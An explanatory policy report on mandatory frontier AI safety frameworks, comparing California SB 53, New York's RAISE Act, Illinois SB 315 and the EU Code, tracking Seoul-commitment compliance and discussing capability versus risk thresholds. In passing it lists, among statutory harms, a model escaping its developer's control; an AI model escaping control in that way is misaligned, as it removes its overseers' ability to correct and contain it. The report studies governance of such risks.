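# A mandatory published frontier safety framework as the core of an international minimum standard

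## What a frontier safety framework is, and what an international floor would require

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it manages the risk that one of them contributes to a disaster. It lists the dangers the company tests for, the test results that call for action, the protections the company will then put in place and the people who decide. Companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California now requires them, the European Union (EU) expects them from companies that sign its code of practice, and New York and Illinois have enacted requirements that take effect in 2027 and 2028. These rules are similar enough to suggest an international minimum, under which every country that hosts a developer of such models would require it to publish and follow a framework.

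Frontier safety frameworks go by several names. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework. The California and New York statutes use the term "frontier AI framework", and the EU's code uses "safety and security framework".

### Which models count as "frontier"

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to measure before a model exists, and a company needs to know early whether a law covers it, so legislators have relied mainly on training compute. This is the total amount of arithmetic a developer uses to fit a model's internal parameters (its weights) to data. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two decimal numbers. The legal thresholds refer to total operations, not operations per second, though writers on these laws sometimes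 confuse the two. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, while a hundred thousand such chips would need just under twelve days.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train (text in the AGORA legislation archive, *California SB 53*, 2025). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that uses 6 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 5 × 10^25 in later refinement exceeds the threshold.

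Under a second test, only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must write a framework. A company that trains an equally powerful model with investors' money but has little revenue need not write one, though it must still report serious incidents and publish some basic facts about each new model.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower and is applied more flexibly. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can amend the threshold without a new act of parliament. Its AI Office, which supervises these models, can exempt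 a model above the threshold. The EU has no revenue test.

The number of companies the American threshold covers is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, used outside estimates from May 2026. It found three models above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, and concluded that SB 53 would reach only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few, because developers seldom disclose their training compute and the statute also covers a company that has only started a training run intended to pass the threshold.

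### What goes into one

An invented company, Larkfield, can show the parts at work. Its framework has a page on biology, with four entries:

- **Threshold.** A model reaches Level 2 if it gives a person with an undergraduate science degree substantially more help towards making a known pathogen than textbooks and a search engine would.
- **Test.** Before each release, Larkfield sets sixty science graduates a written planning exercise. Half of them use the model with its refusals switched off, and half use only a search engine. Outside specialists mark the answers without knowing which group wrote them. If the model group scores on average more than 20 per cent higher, the model is at Level 2.
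- **Safeguard.** Larkfield does not release a Level 2 model until a separate filter blocks dangerous biology requests and no single employee can copy the weights.
- **Decision.** The head of safety signs the test report, the chief executive decides on release, and the board can reverse the decision.

The first entry is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the developer says further safeguards are needed. A risk threshold instead sets how much expected harm is too much, based on likelihood and severity, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. The safeguards are called mitigations, a general term for anything that lowers the risk.

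Real frameworks have much the same parts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, and all twelve described protections for released models and some form of accountability. Anthropic's policy at the time set one threshold at significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI measured help to novices against the tools available in 2021. Larkfield's 20 per cent is more exact than usual. METR singled out only xAI and Magic for heavily emphasizing quantitative benchmarks, and Microsoft said it preferred qualitative thresholds because they are flexible.

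### From company policy to statute

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later, and not all of them kept the promise.

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers, among other things, to be able to shut a model down fully, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that he signed the milder SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The legislature reasoned in the text of the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

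Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She objected at the time that the bill was too vague, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

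The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires, in broad terms, that providers of the most capable models evaluate them and assess and mitigate risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) adds the details, including the duty to have a framework. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

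### The four sets of rules

The table's entries for the three states come from their statutes. The EU entries come from Article 51 and METR's July 2026 summary of the four regimes.

| Rule | Who is covered | Which harms count | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with the EU Code | Providers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, with exemptions above the line and designations below it; no revenue test | "Systemic risk", with no casualty or damage figure. The Code names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | 2 August 2025: duties apply. 2 August 2026: AI Office can enforce |
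| California SB 53 | For the framework duty: developers with a model above 10^26 FLOP and over $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | 1 January 2027: general start. 1 January 2028: framework and audit |

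Two of the dates are easy to get wrong. CSIS says SB 53 applies from January 2027, which is a year late. The section that imposes the framework duty has no delayed start date. The mistake may come from another provision, which requires state agencies to produce annual reports from 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027 but does not require a framework until 2028.

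The rules differ more in the harms they cover than in their compute thresholds, though the table makes this hard to see. In the three states, the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, and the model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Ten separate attacks that kill ten people each fall outside the definition. So does an AI-run campaign of political manipulation in which nobody is hurt, although a signatory of the EU Code would have to assess it.

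### What a framework is not

People often mention frameworks alongside model reports, standards and licences, but the differences between them affect what a duty to publish a framework can achieve.

A model report covers one model. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the risk assessments done under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators, no later than the release of a new frontier model. Larkfield's framework contains the 20 per cent line, and its model report gives the new model's score, perhaps 12 per cent. An outsider needs both to check whether Larkfield kept its word.

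A technical standard is set by a body outside the company and applies to many companies. It might prescribe how to run and score the biology exercise. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, so a framework can use standards where they exist. Where none exist, each company designs its own test, and one company's Level 2 may not mean the same as another's.

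A licence is permission that an authority can refuse. OpenAI favoured licensing for powerful models in 2023, but none of the four regimes adopted it. New York comes closest in form, because New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and the section does not let the state refuse a developer on safety grounds. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The filing requirement is a business registration, and the accompanying framework duty also leaves the release decision with the company.

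### Floors, ceilings and races to the bottom

A floor is a minimum duty that every participating country imposes and may exceed. If California's rules were the floor, Illinois could keep its audit requirement. The floor's scope matters as much as its content. If the thresholds were 10^26 training operations and $500 million in revenue, all four regimes would already cover enough companies to meet the floor. If the threshold were the EU's 10^25 operations with no revenue test, the three states would have to widen their laws.

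A ceiling is a rule that bars lower levels of government from adding stricter requirements. Illinois's SB 315 sets a small one by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state, which prevents cities from adding their own rules. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would set a much larger one. It takes up the core duties of the state laws and, according to CSIS, pairs them with a three-year federal override of state laws on AI development. A person can support the framework duty as a floor in a treaty without supporting it as a ceiling in that bill.

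An international floor is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. In such a race, each government relaxes its rules, or each developer its safeguards, for fear of losing business to a laxer rival. All of them end up with weaker protection than they would have chosen together.

### The argument for this floor

The case for a published framework as the international minimum has four premises.

1. Governments already agree on the duty, or nearly so.
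2. A published framework gives outsiders something they can check.
3. The document binds the company that wrote it.
4. A duty that countries share stops them, and the developers they host, from undercutting one another.

If all four premises hold, every country that hosts a frontier developer has good reason to require at least this much. Premises 2 and 3 bear on whether the duty is worth having even in one country, while premises 1 and 4 bear on whether to make it international. If premise 4 is false, California may still do well to keep SB 53, but there is much less reason for a treaty or common standard. The main remaining benefit would be that companies could write one document for several regulators.

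CSIS found that all nine texts it compared share the same core: a framework, its publication, risk assessment and mitigation. It calls this an emerging global baseline, which somewhat overstates the agreement, because six of the nine are bills from US states. One of those was vetoed and two had not passed by June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three that passed as built on one template, so they are not independent judgments. The other three texts are the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS adds that the texts diverge on which models and which harms they cover, and that voices from the Global South were absent.

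Whether outsiders can check a published framework depends on how the company words it. An outsider with the right data can test Larkfield's 20 per cent, but someone has to judge what counts as "meaningful assistance". The state laws require a large developer to write, implement and comply with its framework, and in California a breach can cost up to $1 million. The same laws let the company rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it is bound only by the version in force.

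The fourth premise has the least direct evidence, and some of that evidence points against it. An earlier version of New York's bill would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but the final text does not. After California settled on its lighter version, the bills in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards it, which CSIS suspects was a "lock-in effect". A shared text can weaken stricter drafts as well as raise standards in countries that have no rules.

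## From the Seoul commitments to the Paris summit: who published a framework

The sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework by a fixed date. No law required one at the time, and breaking the promise carried no penalty, so their record since is the best evidence of how much developers will do without a legal duty.

### What the companies promised

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three "outcomes" and eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V concern managing risk. Signatories agree to assess their frontier models, set thresholds, explain how they will keep risks below them, and invest in improving this work. Paragraph VI, the only one on accountability, commits a company to follow the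 first five and to assign people and resources to the work. Paragraphs VII and VIII, on transparency, commit it to report publicly on how it implements the other commitments and to explain what part governments, academics and the public play in checking it.

Paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments matter most. Under paragraph II, a company sets the thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It should explain how it chose them, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate. It can define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

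Under paragraph IV, the company explains what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. If nobody could build a filter that reliably blocked dangerous requests, Larkfield, the invented company with a Level 2 for biology, would have to stop developing the model, not just delay its release.

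Other passages weaken the promise. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Under the preamble, the eight paragraphs describe the companies' "approaches", which "may evolve in the future" as long as the company publishes its reasons. On a literal reading, Larkfield could delete its promise to stop, publish an explanation and still comply with the commitments. The commitments also apply only to frontier models, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

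Each company was to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. No organization was responsible for checking the frameworks.

The list of signatories grew just before the deadline. The only recorded update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, added new organisations. MLex (2025) identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American coding-model developer Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. Zhipu AI, also Chinese, had signed at Seoul, so three of the twenty signatories were from China.

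### The twenty signatories

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, lists twelve signatories with a framework and eight without. The table follows METR on what counts as a framework. An entry of "none" means the company had not published one by December 2025.

| Signatory | Document | First published | State at the Paris deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Final |
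| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | In use, but labelled "beta" |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Final |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Final |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Final |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | 6 February 2025 | Final |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Final |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Final |
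| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Final |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft February 2025, final 20 August 2025 | Draft |
| IBM | Summary of its existing AI governance practices | Not a framework by METR's count | Missing |
| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | Not a frontier framework by METR's count | Missing |
| Inflection AI | None | | Missing |
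| Mistral AI | None | | Missing |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | Missing |
| Zhipu AI | None | | Missing |
| Magic (joined February 2025) | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024 | Final |
| Nvidia (joined February 2025) | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Missing, then late |
| MiniMax (joined February 2025) | None | | Missing |
| 01.AI (joined February 2025) | None | | Missing |

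Some of these dates are more certain than others. Amazon's file name contains the dates 7 and 9 February, and the address of G42's file contains an upload time on 6 February. Cohere's file name includes only the month. Nvidia's place after the summit is an inference from an earlier edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which listed the draft xAI released in the month of the summit but still counted Nvidia among the companies without a framework.

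A separate count supports the table. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, announced on 19 February. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the tracker's totals in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025): six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The table also divides the first sixteen into ten with a document and six without, so the six that fell short were probably the four with nothing, plus IBM and Samsung.

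Other published counts conflict. On the dates above, only four of the sixteen original signatories had published by December 2024, so the circulating claim that twelve had done so cannot be right. METR's August 2024 survey covered only three policies. The number twelve fits from March 2025 onwards, but it includes Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the sixteen, so the correct denominator is twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) uses that denominator and reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published. That count holds if IBM and Samsung are among the eight. In its March 2025 survey, METR described those two companies' papers as "similar documents" to the frameworks, so a more generous count would be fourteen of twenty.

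The deadline seems to have had an effect. Six of the ten documents from the original signatories appeared in February 2025, after almost nine months in which only Naver had published a first framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul announcement, so the commitments could account for seven at most, and nobody knows how many of those seven companies would have published anyway. The signatories had also volunteered, so they are a poor guide to companies that did not. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed at Seoul, although Zhang and colleagues note that both joined a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release.

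### Three meanings of "met"

Whether a company met its promise depends on the test. An existence test requires only a public document by the deadline. A content test also requires the thresholds and the stopping clause that paragraphs II and IV describe. A conduct test requires the company to do what its document commits it to do. The content figures below combine three lists in METR's March 2025 survey: frameworks with capability thresholds, those with conditions for halting deployment, and those with conditions for halting development.

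| Test | First sixteen | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, counting xAI's draft | 10 | 11 |
| Existence, leaving out the draft | 9 | 10 |
| Content: thresholds, plus a condition for halting either development or deployment | 7 | 8 |
| Content: thresholds, plus conditions for halting both | 6 | 6 |
| Conduct | No reliable count | No reliable count |

### Drafts, late documents and models that are not frontier models

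xAI is the hardest case for the existence test. It released a draft at the time of the Paris summit and set itself a date of 10 May 2025 for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from The Midas Project's findings that the date had passed without one. According to TipRanks' *xAI misses deadline for AI safety framework amidst criticism*, critics objected that the draft applied only to models not then in development. If so, on the day of the deadline it covered none of the models that xAI's customers were using. A document like that shows what a company is considering. It does not show how the company manages its present risks, which is what the Seoul text asked for.

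OpenAI's document was also labeled provisional at the deadline, but the label mattered less. METR quotes a rule from it, which applied to the company's work at the time, that only models scoring "medium" or below after mitigation could be deployed, and only those scoring "high" or below could be developed further. It therefore seems wrong to treat OpenAI's provisional document like xAI's.

xAI's final version came on 20 August 2025, more than six months after Paris. The wording had hardly firmed up. The draft outlined thresholds and procedures "that could be used" to manage safety, and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) outlined those that xAI "may utilize". Nvidia was late too, but by weeks, and it had signed only three days before the deadline. It is hard to hold that against Nvidia as one would against a company with nine months' notice. MiniMax and 01.AI had the same excuse in February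 2025, though it had worn thin by December.

A signatory could also argue that the commitments do not apply to it because it builds no frontier models. The text gives this argument some support, since the only models it mentions are frontier ones. Among the published frameworks, Samsung's comes closest to this case, because it concerns AI that runs on the user's own device, and such models are generally much smaller than the most capable systems. But the threshold for a frontier model rises as the most capable models improve. A company could therefore sign while its models are near the frontier, fall behind as others advance, and owe nothing by the deadline, even though it never chose to withdraw. The better reading is that a signatory in this position should publish a short statement explaining which of its models, if any, the commitments cover. The lack of a frontier model need not prevent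 a company from writing a framework, since METR has written an example for "pre-frontier" AI.

Cohere raises the opposite problem. Its framework counts towards the twelve, but METR notes that it focuses on risks to the company's business customers. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegal discrimination, which are serious harms but not obviously the "severe risks" of the Seoul text, and it sets no capability thresholds. Without Cohere, the number of companies with a framework would fall to ten of twenty, even counting xAI's draft.

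### Documents without the promised thresholds

Six of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed in March 2025 had capability thresholds, a condition for halting deployment and a condition for halting development. These were the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Amazon's had thresholds and a condition for halting deployment, but not one for halting development. Magic's had thresholds and a condition for halting development, but not one for halting deployment. xAI's draft had thresholds but neither condition. The frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no thresholds, though Naver's did have a condition for halting deployment.

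The Midas Project also counted six companies that had fully met the commitments, but its six must differ from METR's, because it put Meta among the failures. METR quotes Meta's framework as committing the company to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated", which is close to the language of paragraph IV. The two counts differ because METR recorded whether an element was present, without judging its quality, while The Midas Project graded each company's follow-through. Its highest grade was only a B-, for Anthropic, and it found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

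METR's tally is therefore an upper limit on compliance with paragraph II. It does not cover whether a company explained its thresholds, gave examples of intolerable situations or consulted its government. SaferAI, a nonprofit that scores frameworks, found in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

The frameworks changed little over the rest of the year. In its December 2025 update, METR found a condition for halting deployment in xAI's final framework and one for halting development in Nvidia's. The number of frameworks with capability thresholds stayed at nine, and the number with all three elements stayed at six.

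### Companies that did and did not act on their documents

No one has audited the signatories as a group against their own frameworks, so evidence on their conduct comes from single episodes. In at least one clear case, a company did what it had promised. In May 2025 Anthropic applied a stricter tier of security and misuse protections when it launched Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues record that this was a precaution, because Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

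xAI offers a contrast. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, covered that launch in July 2025, when the company still had only its draft. The missing reports do not prove that xAI skipped the tests. They do mean that nobody outside could tell whether it had run them, and paragraph VII had promised public transparency on exactly this point.

Companies have retreated furthest from the stopping clause. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development from its policy in February 2026, citing collective action problems, since a company that stops alone loses out while its rivals carry on. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies. They said that Anthropic,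 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

Those four companies are among the six whose documents had all three elements in March 2025. The other two are G42 and Microsoft, and the absence of a complaint about them is weak evidence that they would stop if stopping were costly. The four may not have broken the Seoul commitments, because the preamble allows for approaches that "evolve". A company that deletes the clause and publishes its reasons has arguably followed the procedure. But the clause was the strongest part of the promise, and the public gets little protection if a company can withdraw its promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

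### What governments did in Paris and New Delhi

Twenty-seven countries had also agreed at Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris summit was the natural occasion to compare both sets of promises with results, but CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a marked shift there from the exclusive focus on safety at the two earlier summits towards "action", meaning the adoption of AI.

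Signatories that came to the Paris summit without a framework seem to have faced no public criticism. In the days before the summit, the UK government added names to the list of signatories, while a nonprofit checked whether they had published frameworks. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in Deccan Herald's *Paris summit’s AI pinky promises aren’t enough* that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to run safety tests before release and share the results. His proposal was more demanding than a duty to publish a framework. But even a published list of which signatories had and had not delivered, which needs no new law, would have put more pressure on those that had not.

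The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, produced separate company promises with a confusingly similar name. Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments unveiled at India AI Impact Summit* reports that India's minister Ashwini Vaishnaw presented two voluntary commitments, one on informing policy with evidence of how people use AI and the other on evaluating models in many languages. Neither renews the promise to publish a framework or sets a new date for the companies that missed the old one. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* calls a set of voluntary principles. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the global agenda as moving from AI safety towards diffusion, adoption and development.

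The Seoul promise had one deadline and no follow-up, which limits what anyone can conclude from the eight companies that never published. They may have resisted the idea, or they may have noticed that nobody was asking for a framework. A voluntary scheme with yearly government reviews might have done better, but the Seoul commitments did not test one.

### Publication since Paris

The same twelve companies had frameworks in March 2025 and in December 2025. Activity since March has been among those companies, and much of it has followed legal deadlines. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, and opens with a statement that it complies with that law. xAI had finalized its earlier draft framework six months after the Paris summit, then replaced it four months later with this version, written for a regulator.

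In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported the same pattern on a larger scale, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI publishing fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. It also found that some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The timing alone does not prove that the laws caused the revisions, since the companies' models were also becoming more capable. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026, more than a single statutory deadline would explain. The link is hard to doubt for xAI, whose framework cites the law on its first page.

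Legal deadlines may put less pressure on the eight developers that have not published a framework. SB 53 requires one from them only if they pass both its compute and revenue thresholds. Mistral, as a French company, is more likely to meet the EU's lower threshold. Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese companies could sell models for years without coming under state or European rules if they stay below the compute thresholds or out of those markets.

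## Risk thresholds: what developers must define, and who judges them

The compute thresholds that may leave those developers out determine only which developers a law covers. A developer covered by one of the laws must then set its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous enough to need more protection. The framework's safeguards, sign-offs and any promise to stop take effect only when a model crosses one of these thresholds.

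### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in the three state laws, is based on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. Anyone with the training records can check whether a model crosses it, but it is a rough guide to danger because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

Few capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, contain numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes one for AI systems that speed up AI research. A model can reach the top level, "Critical", by producing a generational advance, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is one generation every four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate.

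A risk threshold needs a likelihood as well as a severity. Larkfield, the invented company, might promise that its models will add no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people. SB 53 sets the severity at 50 deaths but describes the likelihood only as a "foreseeable and material risk."

A calculation with invented figures shows what a risk threshold adds. Suppose 50 people a year with some science training seriously try to make a dangerous pathogen, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With Larkfield's model and no filter, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The model then adds 50 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0045, or a 0.45 per cent chance of a successful attack each year. Larkfield's limit is 0.01 per cent, so its filter has to stop about 98 per cent of these people from getting help. With only a capability threshold, Larkfield would know that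 it needs a filter, but not how good the filter must be.

### Why most frameworks stop at capabilities

The calculation also shows that companies avoid risk thresholds because nobody knows how many people would try to commit mass murder. If the number is 500, the filter has to stop 99.8 per cent of them, and if it is 5, 78 per cent is enough. Larkfield cannot find this number by experiment, although it can test its model on sixty science graduates in a few weeks.

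OpenAI's framework makes a capability a "Tracked Category" only if the company can build a test that measures it closely. The harm must also be plausible, severe, not achievable with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to repair. The legislation also focuses on capabilities. SB 53 concerns thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and the EU Code requires tiers based on capabilities, while risk estimates are optional.

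Some developers have moved part of the way towards risk thresholds. The Google DeepMind framework that METR excerpts sets a level for biological and similar weapons at which a model's help to actors with low to medium resources results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". This is similar to a risk threshold but has no number attached. Google DeepMind (2025) also announced that its assessments would include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California and the EU, reports that the company estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It gives figures for severity, but no probability above which OpenAI would refuse to release a model. Companies probably also avoid publishing the chance of mass death they would accept because the figure would be quoted in later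 lawsuits.

A developer that sets only capability thresholds still has to decide case by case whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this standard "super vague" because sufficiently minimizing risk sounds like the right requirement at any level of capability. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI's framework is reasonably precise about when a model becomes dangerous but gives little detail about when it has become safe enough.

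### What the laws require, word by word

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects. One is "defining and assessing thresholds" that the developer uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The thresholds may have several tiers. The clause does not require the thresholds to be measurable or the developer to explain why it chose them.

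A vague threshold would therefore very likely comply. Larkfield could drop its 20 per cent line and write that a model is at Level 2 when it gives "significant" help with a biological weapon. On this point the California statute demands less than the voluntary Seoul text, under which it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Unlike the Seoul text, the statute has penalties, but they enforce whatever the developer wrote.

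A very high threshold is a less clear-cut case. Suppose Larkfield wrote that a model needs extra safeguards only if it enables an untrained person to kill a million people. The state's lawyers could argue that catastrophic risk under the act starts far lower, so Larkfield's threshold would miss nearly all of it. The verb "describes" weakens this argument, because Larkfield would have described its approach accurately.

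OpenAI's two frameworks show how loosely a developer's risk thresholds can be tied to its definition of severe harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The Frontier Governance Framework adopts the statutory figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. The bar for deaths thus fell at least twentyfold and the bar for damage more than a hundredfold, yet the wording of the top two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons barely changed. The old thresholds may already have been low enough to catch smaller disasters. If not, the harm figures have little influence on where OpenAI sets its thresholds. The newer document does not explain which is the case.

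New York's RAISE Act has the same list but requires a developer to describe how it "handles" each subject. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thinks the difference may have no substance. If anything, she writes, "handles" hints at working practice more than at a general description. METR wrote in July 2026 that New York requires more detailed frameworks than California, but gave no example. Courts seem very unlikely to treat the same threshold differently in the two states because of this verb. A more important difference is that New York's regulator can make rules under the version of the act Gluck compared, so it could later define an adequate threshold.

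The EU Code goes further. Commitment 4 requires signatories to set criteria for accepting a systemic risk, and Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the signatory decides that a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes in part, a signatory defines "appropriate" tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. In its report on each model, the signatory must also explain to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable.

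| Text | What a developer must do about thresholds | Could a vague threshold comply? | Could a very high threshold comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain the choice | Not easily, since it should be possible to assess a crossing | Yes, with an explanation |
| California SB 53 | Describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing them | Very likely | Probably |
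| New York RAISE Act | Describe how it "handles" the same | Very likely, unless the regulator makes rules | Probably, with the same exception |
| EU Code | Define measurable tiers, one of them not yet reached, and justify accepting the risk | Not on paper | Yes, if the AI Office accepts the justification |

A threshold described as "measurable" may still be vague. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the highest depends on whether a model can break into "many" well-protected systems, with no figure for how many. The rule requiring an unreached tier ensures that a signatory always has a tier above its current models, but a developer can satisfy it by describing a very remote danger. Even so, the Code includes a test for the threshold itself and an official who can reject the developer's reasoning, both of which the state laws lack. An international minimum standard that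 copied only the American wording would require developers to set thresholds but would not require those thresholds to be useful.

### Who should set them

The first argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they have the models, the staff who can draw out a model's full abilities and the results of earlier tests. The science also changes faster than a statute can. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working attacks on publicly known software flaws. OpenAI worried that material about these flaws had leaked into the training data, so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws. A law that had fixed a passing score on the original test would have been out of date almost at once. Microsoft, as quoted by METR, similarly defends qualitative thresholds on the grounds that the understanding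 of frontier risk is still "nascent and evolving".

But knowing how to measure a danger does not give anyone the right to decide how much of it other people should bear. California's legislature did not need a benchmark to choose the figure of 50 deaths, and that figure has not become outdated. Flexible thresholds can keep up with changing science, but they also help a company that wants to move a threshold as its models approach it.

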